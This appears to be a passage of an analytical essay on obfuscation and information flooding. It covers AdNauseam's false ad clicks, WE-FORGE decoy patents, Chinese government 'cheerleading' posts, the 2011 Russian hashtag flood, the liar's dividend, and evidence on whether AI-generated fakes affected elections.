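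If an advertising network discards a user's clicks, Howe and Nissenbaum count that as a success for the user, because the network can no longer use clicks to profile them, though other people gain nothing. They also admit that someone who hides all advertisements makes no real clicks for the false ones to cover. That person's protection comes mostly from blocking the advertisements.

Howe and Nissenbaum justify the clicking by arguing that privacy is partly a collective good, like clean air. An ordinary blocker protects only the person who installs it, whereas false clicks could make everyone's profiles less valuable and advertisers less willing to pay for tracking. Clicking also makes sense as a protest, but the collective benefit would need far more users than AdNauseam has had. It had about 60,000 at the start of 2017, when more than a billion people used Google's Chrome browser.

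### Did the clicks count?

In January 2021 MIT Technology Review published a test by Nissenbaum and the media scholar Lee McGuigan. They opened one Google account as an advertiser and another as the owner of a website that carried advertisements, then let AdNauseam click on advertisements in several browsers. People used some of the browsers, and four ran automatically, including one that clicked on more than 900 Google advertisements in a week. Google accepted clicks from the browsers that people used and from three of the automated ones. It charged the advertiser's account and eventually sent the website's owner a cheque for $100. InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google’s Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy* quotes the conclusion that AdNauseam works "most of the time".

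The cheque is good evidence that Google counted the clicks, even though one of AdNauseam's creators helped to run the test. But in their own paper, Howe and Nissenbaum had called for evidence that false clicks also change the resulting profile, which the test didn't measure. When Google accepts a false click, the advertiser pays and Google shares the money with the website, so in the short run the tool increases the income of the company whose tracking it is meant to resist.

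In January 2017, Google banned AdNauseam from its Chrome store, citing a rule that each extension must have a single clear purpose, and stopped people from installing it by hand. Howe and Nissenbaum doubted this reason, since other blockers that worked in the same way stayed in the store. Google has since shut out uBlock Origin, the blocker whose code AdNauseam uses. According to Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026), version 150 of Chrome removed the last setting that kept it running. AdNauseam also runs on Firefox, but a user who wants to obfuscate still depends on whoever makes the browser. Richards and Hartzog object more generally that obfuscation looks like self-reliance but often fails without trustworthy designers and intermediaries.

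### Decoy files

Companies use decoys against people who break into their networks. A defender can leave a file called passwords.txt where an intruder will find it and set an alarm to go off when anyone opens it. Security staff call this a honey file. A canary file is a similar fake placed among real documents. False passwords can serve the same purpose, since legitimate users have no reason to try them. Some website owners now set similar traps for AI crawlers.

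When decoys raise an alarm, an intruder takes a risk with each document they open. Suppose a folder holds one real document and twelve decoys, and an intruder who can't tell them apart opens them one at a time. The intruder has a 1 in 13 chance of reaching the real one without setting off an alarm, and will open six decoys first on average. The alarm doesn't help much if the intruder copies the whole folder in seconds and reads it elsewhere, and the defender then has to hope that the intruder can't tell which document is real.

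Making a single realistic decoy by hand takes several months, by one estimate. *Using Word Embeddings to Deter Intellectual Property Theft* (Abdibayev, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes WE-FORGE, a system that automates the work to protect technical documents such as patents. The paper cites a finding that companies take 312 days on average to discover intrusions that exploit previously unknown flaws.

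WE-FORGE learns the vocabulary of a field from a large set of documents, such as 10,000 computer science patents. It gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects which other words appear near it, so words used in similar ways get similar numbers. It then groups similar words into 1,000 clusters. Each word is a candidate to replace any other word in its cluster.

Given a real document, the system scores each noun by how often it appears there and how rare it is elsewhere:

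importance = occurrences in this document × log(documents in the collection ÷ documents containing the word)

If a noun appears 12 times in a patent but in only 100 of the 10,000 others, it scores about 55 (using natural logarithms). A noun like "system" that appears 40 times and is in 9,000 of the others scores about 4. Abdibayev and colleagues sorted the nouns into twenty bands by score and replaced only those in bands 14 to 19. Changing lower-scoring nouns would leave the secret intact, and changing those in the top band might reveal that the patent is fake.

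WE-FORGE then has to decide which nouns to change in which fake. It looks for the set of changes that makes this quantity as small as possible:

sum of (distance to replacement × importance of the noun) − λ × variety among the fakes

Distance here means how far apart two words' embeddings are. Small distances keep a fake believable, but a fake that changed too little would reveal the secret, so each one must replace at least four nouns and reach a minimum total distance from the original. The last term favors fakes that change different nouns, and λ sets its weight. The "explicit" version calculates both which nouns to replace and what to replace them with. The "implicit" version calculates only which nouns to replace, then draws the replacements at random from their clusters, which makes them harder to predict. Some changes are clumsy, so the document's author can check and overrule them.

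The computer science test used ten patents with twelve fakes each, six from each version. Readers gave their first, second and third choices for the original. The table compares two sets of results with blind guessing among all thirteen documents.

| What readers chose | Blind guess | Main group of readers | Computer science graduate students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original, as first choice | 8% | 23% | 31% |
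| Fake from the implicit version, as first choice | 46% | 45% | 42% |
| Fake from the explicit version, as first choice | 46% | 32% | 27% |
| Original, among the three choices | 23% | 44% | 52% |

Even the graduate students got their first choice wrong about 70% of the time, so a thief who trusted one of them would probably build the wrong thing. In Scientific American's *AI Creates False Documents That Fake Out Hackers*, Subrahmanian, who led the work, said the point was to "make it harder" for thieves. Someone who stole a drug formula, for instance, might have to try several recipes in a laboratory.

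But the students were four times as likely as a blind guesser to pick the original. It got 31% of their first choices, while the average fake got about 6%. A thief who asked several experts and went with the most popular choice could therefore do much better than a single expert, unless one fake was unusually convincing. Real thieves may also have clues that the students lacked, such as emails that mention the correct version.

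*Controllable Fake Document Infilling for Cyber Deception* (2022) identifies further weaknesses in WE-FORGE, which must learn new word embeddings for each collection, finds few replacements for some words, and changes nouns without regard to context. The 2022 system instead adapts an existing language model, and more than 40 volunteers reviewed about 1,400 of its fakes. Subrahmanian's group has also revised its method. In *A Psycholinguistics-Inspired Method to Counter IP Theft using Fake Documents*, Denisenko, Zhang and colleagues choose replacements partly by how surprising a reader would find them.

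### Is it fair?

Few people object to lying to a burglar, but lying to an advertising network is more contentious, partly because it can harm third parties. Brunton and Nissenbaum ask anyone who makes an obfuscation tool whether its aims are laudable and whether something else could achieve them with fewer downsides. Howe and Nissenbaum apply both questions to AdNauseam.

They defend its dishonesty by arguing that online tracking is itself secretive and goes against most users' wishes. This is a fair answer to the trackers, but a weaker one to a small business that pays for a click on its advertisement from someone who never saw it. Critics call that click fraud. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that fraudsters click to make money, whereas AdNauseam's users gain nothing financially. The two differ in motive, and perhaps in law, but the advertiser loses the same amount either way. The loss is also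 deliberate, since AdNauseam's makers want to disrupt the business of tracking.

The charge that AdNauseam wastes bandwidth is easier to answer. Howe and Nissenbaum call it "ironic at best", given how much bandwidth advertisers and trackers use themselves. In their tests, pages loaded faster with AdNauseam than with no blocker, and the browser contacted fewer outside companies. uBlock Origin, which blocks ads without clicking on them, did better still, so the false clicks do add some overhead.

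Free riding is a harder problem. Websites offer free articles because advertisers pay for them, and a user who blocks advertisements leaves other readers to support the site by accepting tracking. Howe and Nissenbaum answer that trackers were never entitled to people's data, that advertising can work without tracking, and that AdNauseam spares sites which promise to respect a "do not track" request. The entitlement argument is persuasive against trackers but is a weaker answer to publishers, because few sites made that promise and a small publisher can't easily change how the advertising market works. If an advertising network decides that a site's readers are bots, the publisher may lose income.

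AdNauseam's stated purpose is to pollute data, so its makers have to argue that doing so is justified. The argument is plausible for advertising profiles but doesn't extend to every database. Search logs, for example, can also help researchers spot disease outbreaks, and TrackMeNot's fake queries could mislead them too. Statisticians can add noise in known amounts, through methods such as randomised response and differential privacy, so that totals stay usable, but TrackMeNot and AdNauseam don't attempt this.

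Richards and Hartzog accept obfuscation as a last resort but call it "second-best" privacy. They argue that it leaves individuals to protect themselves, breeds distrust and distracts from better laws. Howe and Nissenbaum, writing at about the same time, saw little progress on regulation. Neither side was entirely right about the law. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018 and gave people rights to see and delete data about them, but tracking did not stop. People can use obfuscation while legal reform continues, and someone hiding from a violent partner can't wait for a new law. The objection that obfuscation burdens individuals is stronger, because the people most at risk are often the least able to find and run obfuscation tools.

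### The same method in stronger hands

Many of Brunton and Nissenbaum's examples of obfuscation come from the powerful, though they present it as a weapon of the weak. When an estimated 6 million drivers had radar detectors, the French government put out devices that set off the detectors without measuring speed. Drivers could slow down at every warning or risk a fine. Here a state uses noise against its citizens, and it probably makes the roads safer.

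Other cases are uglier. After Russia's 2011 parliamentary elections, protesters used the Twitter hashtag for Triumfalnaya, a square in Moscow, to share news and make plans. Thousands of accounts that had barely posted before began posting patriotic slogans and gibberish under the same hashtag, some of them dozens of times an hour. The protesters' messages soon became hard to find.

After Bishop Juan José Gerardi, a defender of human rights, was murdered in Guatemala in 1998, members of the military came under suspicion. According to Francisco Goldman's account, which Brunton and Nissenbaum retell, people threatened by the investigation produced too many witnesses and conflicting stories, and didn't need anyone to believe a particular one.

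Brunton and Nissenbaum's questions about aims and alternatives can give grounds to condemn the Guatemalan soldiers and excuse the person running TrackMeNot, even though both use much the same technique. Where the noise goes also matters, because AdNauseam puts false clicks into records that advertisers keep for their own use, while the soldiers put false stories into an investigation that other people needed to learn who had killed the bishop.

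## The case that flooding destroys shared verification

Critics of deliberate noise argue that flooding a channel many people rely on is a form of censorship, and that it can work where arrests and bans would fail. The channel might be a murder inquiry that people follow to learn who did it, or a protest hashtag they use to decide whether to join.

The law professor Tim Wu, in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?* (2018), bases the argument on the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. When few people could afford to publish, censors targeted speakers. Now almost anyone can publish, and speakers compete for listeners' limited attention. A government can therefore suppress a critic's speech by flooding listeners with other speech, since few of them will search through it to find what the critic said.

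Wu thinks American law is badly prepared for flooding. During the First World War, the US government jailed opponents of the war, including the Socialist leader Eugene Debs, and ran a propaganda agency of more than 150,000 people. A few judges came to regret the prosecutions, and their opinions became the basis of modern First Amendment protection of free speech. Those opinions didn't address the propaganda, although Wu believes it probably influenced wartime speech more than the prosecutions did. Flooding can also drown out dissidents without giving them the publicity an arrest might bring. Wu concludes that it can be just as effective as older forms of censorship, but he supports this with examples rather than measurements.

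In her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017) divided Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening people with punishment, which the government mostly reserves for journalists, activists and others with a large audience. Friction makes information slow or expensive to reach, as the Great Firewall does by blocking foreign websites. Flooding surrounds information with distracting material. Roberts describes friction and flooding as a tax on information, because people can still get it if they spend enough time or money.

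For example, suppose it takes ten seconds to read a post, and someone wants to find five useful ones about a protest. If half the posts are useful, the search takes under two minutes. If a flood reduces the useful share to one in twenty, it takes about 17 minutes. Many people will give up before then, even though nobody has deleted any posts.

Roberts's evidence that small inconveniences matter comes mainly from friction. Software that gets round the Firewall is available, yet surveys suggest that only about 3–5% of urban residents use it. Those who knew about it but didn't use it mostly said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear. The burden also falls unequally, since the people who get round the Firewall tend to be richer and better educated. But people will make the effort when they notice the obstacle and care enough. When the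 government suddenly blocked Instagram during protests in Hong Kong, Roberts and a colleague believe that users in mainland China downloaded millions of these tools. A flood is harder to notice than a blocked app, so it may provoke less of this reaction, though that is an inference from how people respond to friction.

### The Zhanggong emails

The best evidence of how a government floods a channel comes from two years of emails leaked from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southern China. An anonymous blogger published them in December 2014. People had suspected for years that the Chinese government paid commentators to pose as ordinary citizens online. These commentators were known as the "50c party" because they were rumoured to earn 50 Chinese cents a post, and most journalists and scholars believed their job was to argue with the government's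 critics.

King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. Commentators had sent the office copies as proof of their work. Nearly all the posts came from more than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. King and colleagues found no sign of bots or of payment per post. Government employees seem to have written the posts as part of their jobs.

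King and colleagues read a random sample of 200 posts and sorted them by content. None argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. Most were what they call cheerleading, such as "I love China" or a tribute to revolutionary martyrs. They then used statistical software to estimate each category's share of all the posts.

To find out whether Zhanggong was typical, they needed to recognise such accounts elsewhere without relying on what the accounts posted. They derived two rules from the leaked accounts for use on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. An account was suspect if it had commented on or forwarded a post by the county government and had no more than ten followers. They applied these rules in 100 counties, drawn at random from 1,338 with a similar structure.

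| Posts examined | Cheerleading | Praise or suggestions, without argument | Factual reporting | Argument or taunting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaked posts | 80% | 14% | very few | almost none |
| All posts by leaked Weibo accounts | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
| Other suspect accounts in Zhanggong | 57% | 22% | 16% | 4% |
| Suspect accounts in 100 counties | 64% | 9% | 18% | 8% |

To check the rules, the researchers posed as ordinary users and sent private messages that praised a comment and asked whether its author had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Among those who replied, 59% of the suspects said yes, compared with 57% of the people whom the leak had already exposed and 19% of a comparison group of other users. The close match between the first two figures supports the rules. But only 6.5% of those contacted replied, and the researchers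 kept the sample size secret to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge how precise the match is.

The well-known estimate of 448 million posts a year rests on a longer chain of assumptions. The archive held 30,215 posts from one year. King and colleagues had found 1,031 suspect accounts in Zhanggong, of which 202 were in the archive, so they multiplied the number of posts by 1,031/202 and got about 154,000, or 0.531 posts per internet user in the district. They applied this rate to Jiangxi, the surrounding province, and scaled the result to China's 618 million internet users.

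The last two steps use inconsistent figures for Jiangxi's internet users. The calculation assumes about 20 million users to get a total for the province, but then divides that total by 14.68 million to get a rate. This raises the rate from 0.531 to 0.7255. Applying Zhanggong's own rate to the whole country gives about 328 million posts. Either way the number is very large, but it depends on a single district being typical.

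The researchers estimate that about 212 million of the 448 million posts went to commercial platforms, which carried some 80 billion posts a year. They put the government's share at one post in 178, but that is the ratio for all 448 million. Counting only the 212 million, the share is about one in 380. If they were spread evenly, so few posts would hardly hinder anyone.

But the posts came in bursts. After riots at Shanshan in Xinjiang, at the other end of the country, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. highlighting popular posts about the violence. By 8 p.m. it had reported to the city that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi's "China Dream" slogan. Another burst of 3,500 posts followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi.

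King and colleagues infer that the government wanted to change the subject whenever people might gather in the streets. Shanshan is good evidence for this because the timing is so close. The largest burst, more than 18,000 posts honouring the dead around Tomb Sweeping Day, is more ambiguous. The holiday has been an occasion for protest, but any propaganda office would also praise martyrs then. The leak gives good grounds for thinking the government meant to distract people, but the researchers could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone.

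### A drowned hashtag and a murdered bishop

There is better evidence of what readers saw during the Russian hashtag flood of December 2011. Thomas, Grier and Paxson, in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, had access to Twitter's own records. They identified 25,860 fake accounts that sent 440,793 tweets over two days, aimed at twenty hashtags used to discuss the disputed election. At the peak, the accounts sent 1,846 tweets a minute. Krebs on Security (2011) quoted a researcher who saw runs of five to seven identical tweets.

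The accounts probably came from a market that normally serves spammers. Thomas and colleagues found about 975,000 similar accounts, most of which had never posted. Only 1% of the fake accounts' logins came from Russia, compared with 56% for real users in the same discussions, and many seem to have come through hijacked computers. The attacker remains unknown. A photo caption in Nautilus blames the Russian authorities, but the Twitter data don't establish that. Verkamp and Gupta's *Five Incidents, One Theme* also examines Twitter spam around political events in China, Syria and Mexico.

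The flood was most effective against people who searched for the newest tweets first. Twitter's default search, which ranked results by popularity and the searcher's connections, returned 53% fewer bot tweets. The reduction was 64% among the five most recent results, which people were most likely to see. More than 80% of searches used this default, so most searchers had some protection. Nobody measured whether the flood kept anyone away from a protest.

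The Chinese posts and the Russian gibberish mostly buried true reports without contradicting them. The people threatened by the inquiry into Bishop Gerardi's murder instead produced a surplus of witnesses with conflicting stories. According to Brunton and Nissenbaum, the obvious move would have been to frame one innocent person, but observers would have assumed that the evidence was planted. The conflicting stories were harder to dismiss, because each piece of evidence cast doubt on the others. Francisco Goldman, who wrote a book about the case, called it an "endlessly exploitable situation".

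Brunton and Nissenbaum think the noise was aimed mainly at the wider public, since the military could deal with investigators, judges and journalists in other ways, including bribery and murder. The false leads could make any verdict look doubtful. Yet the inquiry brought at least a few of the soldiers responsible to justice. The false leads made the truth harder to establish, but people who kept checking, at great personal risk, could still establish some of it.

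### When people stop checking

Flooding can stop people from seeing a true report, or it can leave them unable to tell whether the report is true. The claim that flooding destroys shared verification depends mainly on the second harm. The leaked posts from Zhanggong are good evidence of an attempt at the first but much weaker evidence of the second, since a post like "I love China" doesn't cast doubt on any report.

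Suppose a recording appears that seems to show police beating a prisoner. A viewer starts out thinking it equally likely that the beating did or didn't happen. If it did, there is a 60% chance that such a recording would surface. If it didn't, there is some chance *q* that somebody would have faked one. After seeing the recording, the viewer should believe in the beating with probability

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + *q*)

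When good fakes are rare and *q* is 1%, this comes to 98%. If *q* rises to 30%, the figure falls to 67%. If *q* reaches 60%, the figure is 50%, where the viewer started, so the recording is worthless as evidence. The viewer is right to doubt everything in a channel where fakes are as common as genuine recordings.

Flooding weakens corrections in the same way. Proof of a forgery may change the mind of someone who believes one forged recording, but someone who thinks anything could be forged has the same reason to doubt the proof. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Wu quotes, saw this in Turkey. She describes the government spreading so much mixed truth and falsehood that people "give up trying to figure out what the truth might be".

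People can still judge a recording by who vouches for it instead of by how it looks. That works as long as they trust someone to vouch for it, but in Tufekci's account, the Turkish government relied most heavily on discrediting independent sources.

Doubt also makes it harder for people to act together. Suppose a strike requires all twelve members of a committee to believe that a factory is unsafe. If each member has a 95% chance of being convinced, independently of the others, the chance that all twelve are convinced is 54%. If each member's chance drops to 80%, the chance for all twelve falls to 7%. Real committees talk things over, which makes the drop less steep, but a modest loss of confidence in each person can still leave a group unable to agree.

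Flooding may, however, work as censorship without making anyone doubt the facts. King and colleagues argue that the Chinese government lets people complain about officials and policies, partly because the complaints help it monitor local leaders. They argue that it aims most of its censorship and flooding at posts that might bring people onto the streets. On this account, people can all know that something is wrong and still be unable to organise because they lack a shared sense of when and where others will act.

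King and colleagues also collected 128 posts by users whom others had accused of belonging to the 50c party. About 65% of the posts contained arguments or taunts, which real 50c commentators almost never wrote. The accused included a comedian and a former chief economist of the World Bank. People knew that some users were fake citizens, but they often suspected people who were probably just expressing an opinion.

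### The liar's dividend

When fakes are common, a guilty person can exploit this kind of suspicion by dismissing true evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of doing this the "liar's dividend". Syria's president Bashar al-Assad tried to dismiss an Amnesty International report this way, saying that "you can forge anything these days". People can also reject real evidence when no one is lying. In Gabon, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake (a realistic synthetic video) helped set off an unsuccessful coup.

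In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno used five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether the tactic works. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The researchers then showed some participants an invented response from the politician and others no response, and asked them all whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

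The false claim had two main versions. One stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents to rally supporters. The table shows the change in support, compared with saying nothing, in an experiment in February 2021 and its repetition in November 2022. Changes are measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers vary.

| Politician's false claim | After a written report | After a video |
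| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hard to know what's true", 2021 | +0.19 | no clear gain |
| "Hard to know what's true", 2022 | +0.24 | no clear gain |
| Blaming opponents, 2021 | +0.15 | no clear gain |
| Blaming opponents, 2022 | +0.21 | +0.14 |

These effects are moderate. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of those who read the report and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw either false claim. Calling the report fake also helped the politician more than apologizing did.

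Video evidence was much harder to discredit, probably because people thought it was harder to fake. The one exception was a 2022 experiment in which blaming opponents worked even against video. This may be because more participants had heard of deepfakes by then, but the experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high, and recruited its participants from a different source.

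Whether the prevalence of fakes produces the gain is less clear. The experiments didn't vary how common fakes were, and Schiff and colleagues say only that crying fake worked at least as well as a plain denial. Politicians could deny things long before deepfakes, so part of the dividend may come from denial itself. The false claims didn't consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, and they generally didn't reduce trust in the media. Some participants may have wanted an excuse to stay loyal, which would be bad for accountability but would not be the collapse of belief that Wu and Tufekci fear.

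Experiments with synthetic video give more direct support to the idea that fakes spread doubt. In 2020 the political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed British participants a synthetic video of Barack Obama. More participants were left unsure than were deceived, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. In 2022 John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow reported that warning people about deepfakes didn't help them spot fakes, but made them more likely to think that real videos were fake. Both studies measured short-term reactions in surveys, so they don't show that anyone has permanently given up on video. They also predate today's much more convincing synthetic video.

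### When plausible items cost almost nothing

Zhanggong's commentators wrote their posts by hand. At a minute each, 448 million posts would take about 3,700 people a year of full-time work. A language model could write the same number for about $22,000, assuming 50 tokens (word fragments) per post and a price of one dollar per million tokens. Other costs would remain, such as accounts and computers to post from, but paying people to write would no longer be a serious obstacle.

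The first prediction is therefore more flooding, by more people, with items that are harder to recognise. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 43 specialists who deal with online scams, harassment, election interference and other abuse. The specialists agreed that AI makes attacks larger and faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. They also expected attackers to have the advantage at first and defenders to use AI to catch up. This is informed opinion, though most of the researchers work at Google, which has a stake in how people see AI.

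The computer scientist Emilio Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, goes further and predicts that people may come to discount digital evidence altogether. He expects societies to drift towards either credulity, in which people believe convincing fakes, or cynicism, in which they believe nothing, including what is true. In the example of the recording, *q* would rise as fakes became easier to make, and the arithmetic would then favour cynicism unless people found another way to tell which recordings are real. Whether *q* has risen that far is an open question, and *q* probably differs a great deal between a blurry clip from an unknown account and footage from a reporter whom people trust.

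Ferrara also expects false witnesses to become easy to produce. In Guatemala, someone had to find people willing to tell each conflicting story. AI can invent a witness with a face, a voice, documents and a consistent online history, and answer questions in that person's name. It can also tailor a different story to each small group, so that a correction never reaches the people who saw the original claim. AI systems can already do each of these things separately. The prediction that somebody will combine them to defeat a murder inquiry is an inference, and courts can still ask a witness to appear in person.

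The prediction about cynicism has the least direct support. It implies that people will respond less to corrections as fakes multiply. In another of their experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could erase what the politician gained by falsely calling the story fake, so those participants had clearly not given up on the truth. Repeating that experiment now, with scandals caught on video, would be a fair test of whether people are still as willing to listen to corrections.

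## The case that flooding changes less than feared

In the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many commentators predicted that AI fakes would soon leave people unable to tell what was true. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, called these fears overblown. They argued that false content was already plentiful and easy to produce, and that most people ignored it.

### Supply and demand

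On this account, demand limits how much false content people consume. Extra supply matters only if people want more false content than they can find. They could already find it free, while good journalism often sits behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumed very little of it. A small group of very active users consumed most of it. They had the same access as everyone else, but they had low trust in institutions or were strongly partisan. Similarly, people can find conspiracy theories online in any country, but these theories are more popular in more corrupt countries.

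Better fakes would add little because crude ones already work. Photoshop has long let people make convincing fake images, and a false story succeeds mainly because it supports a narrative its readers already hold. AI may also improve honest journalism, which has a far larger audience. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to add more readings of the former than of the latter. The ratio is so high because of the difference in audience. If 95 of every 100 news items people read are reliable, making those 1% more appealing adds about one reading, and the other five would have to become 19% more appealing to add as many.

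Flooding also has a limited effect because people don't gain reading time when there is more to read. Suppose someone reads 30 items a day, 28 from outlets they know and two from an open feed in which half the items are junk. If a flood multiplies the junk in the feed by ten, ten of every eleven items there are junk, but this reader sees about 1.8 junk items a day, up from one.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) answer the flooding argument by arguing that most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, and that those sources would ruin their reputations by publishing AI fakes. They therefore question why fakes from strangers would cause confusion.

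They add that persuading people is hard even for those who get their attention. In one analysis of 40 field experiments, campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine more experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. Another team showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months and found only small effects on turnout.

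### What the counts found

About half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024. Simon and Altay gathered counts of AI fakes from researchers, fact-checkers and platforms.

| Place | Items examined | Share made with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
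| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers identified around elections | under 1% |

The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European Union and French elections combined.

Many of the AI items that people found were not meant to deceive. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in a database kept by the magazine WIRED and found no deceptive intent in 39. These included parodies, translated speeches and a voice clone that a candidate with laryngitis used to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated the cost of making a similar fake without AI, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. One Indian forger made the opposition leader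 Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory just by cutting the word "not" from a speech.

The database may have missed many cases. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 over a somewhat longer period. Fact-checkers' percentages also depend on what they choose to check and whether they recognise AI material, which is particularly hard with text. The counts are therefore better evidence that deepfakes did not dominate election falsehoods than of how much AI material circulated.

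Slovakia may be an exception to the reassuring record. In 2023, a fake recording that suggested a pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud went viral two days before the parliamentary election, which a pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling probably explain the clip's popularity and the result. Nobody can rule out that the clip also changed some votes. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence excludes strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtler ones.

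The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test, because campaigns were using AI on a large scale. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That was more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, which implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000. Many of the advertisements did not disclose their use of AI (Franz and Ridout, 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*).

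Republican-affiliated groups made 90% of the AI-generated advertisements, and the Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won his race in Texas. Javaid (2026) judges, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that the advertisements did not sway voters. An election has no control group, so the Republicans might have lost by more without them. But the result fits the advertising experiments and is hard to reconcile with the idea that a campaign can win an election simply by using AI.

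### What the makers wanted

For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people about what they used AI for. They interviewed 35 in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and 37 in India just after its vote that June. The Taiwanese group consisted of people who track manipulation, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The Indian group also included influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make political content.

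The researchers sorted AI portrayals of candidates by whether they flattered or attacked the candidate, and by whether the use of AI was obvious.

| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | "Soft fake", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fake", such as a speech dubbed into another language with the candidate's permission |
| Hostile | "Deep roast", such as rivals' faces swapped into a comic film scene | "Deepfake", such as a speech altered to include controversial remarks |

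Most people interviewed in both countries had expected deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian makers mainly wanted to persuade, and they often made the use of AI obvious to avoid lawsuits and losing clients. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had deliberately made one image "more cartoony". He said viewers who agreed with its message did not care whether it was real.

This supports the sceptics on deception, but the Taiwanese interviews support the critics on flooding. People there worried about "distortion", meaning continual efforts to distract from some stories and amplify others. After the government mistakenly called a satellite a missile in the English version of an alert, AI-written posts spread in bursts. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, called the wider effort "a denial of service on the democratic language". In a denial-of-service attack, someone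 sends a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through.

AI also makes this kind of flood harder to recognise. Identical tweets, like those that buried the Moscow protest hashtag, are easy to filter. A language model can reword one message hundreds of times, a technique researchers call AIPasta. An Indian influencer said varied wording mattered for getting a hashtag to trend, because fact-checkers notice repetition. Daepp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a genuine consensus in reworded posts than in copied ones. In the model of decoys and checks, rewording raises the false-alarm rate *f*.

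Their interviews also led Daepp and colleagues to dispute the sceptics' view that deepfakes are scarce because demand is saturated and audiences are hard to reach. A campaign can buy an audience from influencers and content farms. Daepp and colleagues give more weight to law and reputation, which restrain people with names to protect but do little to restrain anonymous accounts or operators abroad. However, they interviewed no makers in Taiwan, where this matters most, so their account of why people flood Taiwanese discussion comes from people trying to stop the flooding.

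### Beliefs, votes and attention

Most of the sceptics' evidence is about what people believe or how they vote, but Wu and Roberts argue that flooding distracts people and makes true reports harder to find. The advertising experiments don't test this, since a voter whom no advertisement persuades may still not find out where a protest is starting. The argument from demand also misses much of their point, because noise can get in the way even when nobody wants it, as with the gibberish under the Moscow hashtag and the foil on German radar.

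The election counts are only partly relevant because they cover false items, usually ones that had spread widely or reached a fact-checker. A flood can consist of posts that are neither false nor popular. For example, a database of deepfakes would not include the millions of cheerful patriotic posts that Chinese officials wrote.

The evidence about where attention goes answers the charge, at least for a reader who gets 28 of 30 daily items from familiar outlets. Someone trying to follow a protest may have to get all 30 from the open feed, where the same flood would cut the number of useful items from 15 to fewer than three. Simon and Altay accept that flooding is a concern when people are very unsure whom to trust and can't control what they see. Those conditions are common in the cases critics cite, including Tufekci's account of Turkey.

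Simon and Altay limit their claim to broadly democratic countries. In autocracies, they expect blackouts, surveillance and violence to matter more than AI, partly because election outcomes there are largely settled in advance. That is probably right about elections, but the Chinese posts seem to have been meant to prevent protests.

Even in a democracy, familiar outlets protect their readers only if they keep the fakes out. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). This was a very small flood, and it is little evidence about national broadcasters, which have more staff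 to check a new contributor. But it weakens the assumption that fakes will stay with sources nobody trusts.

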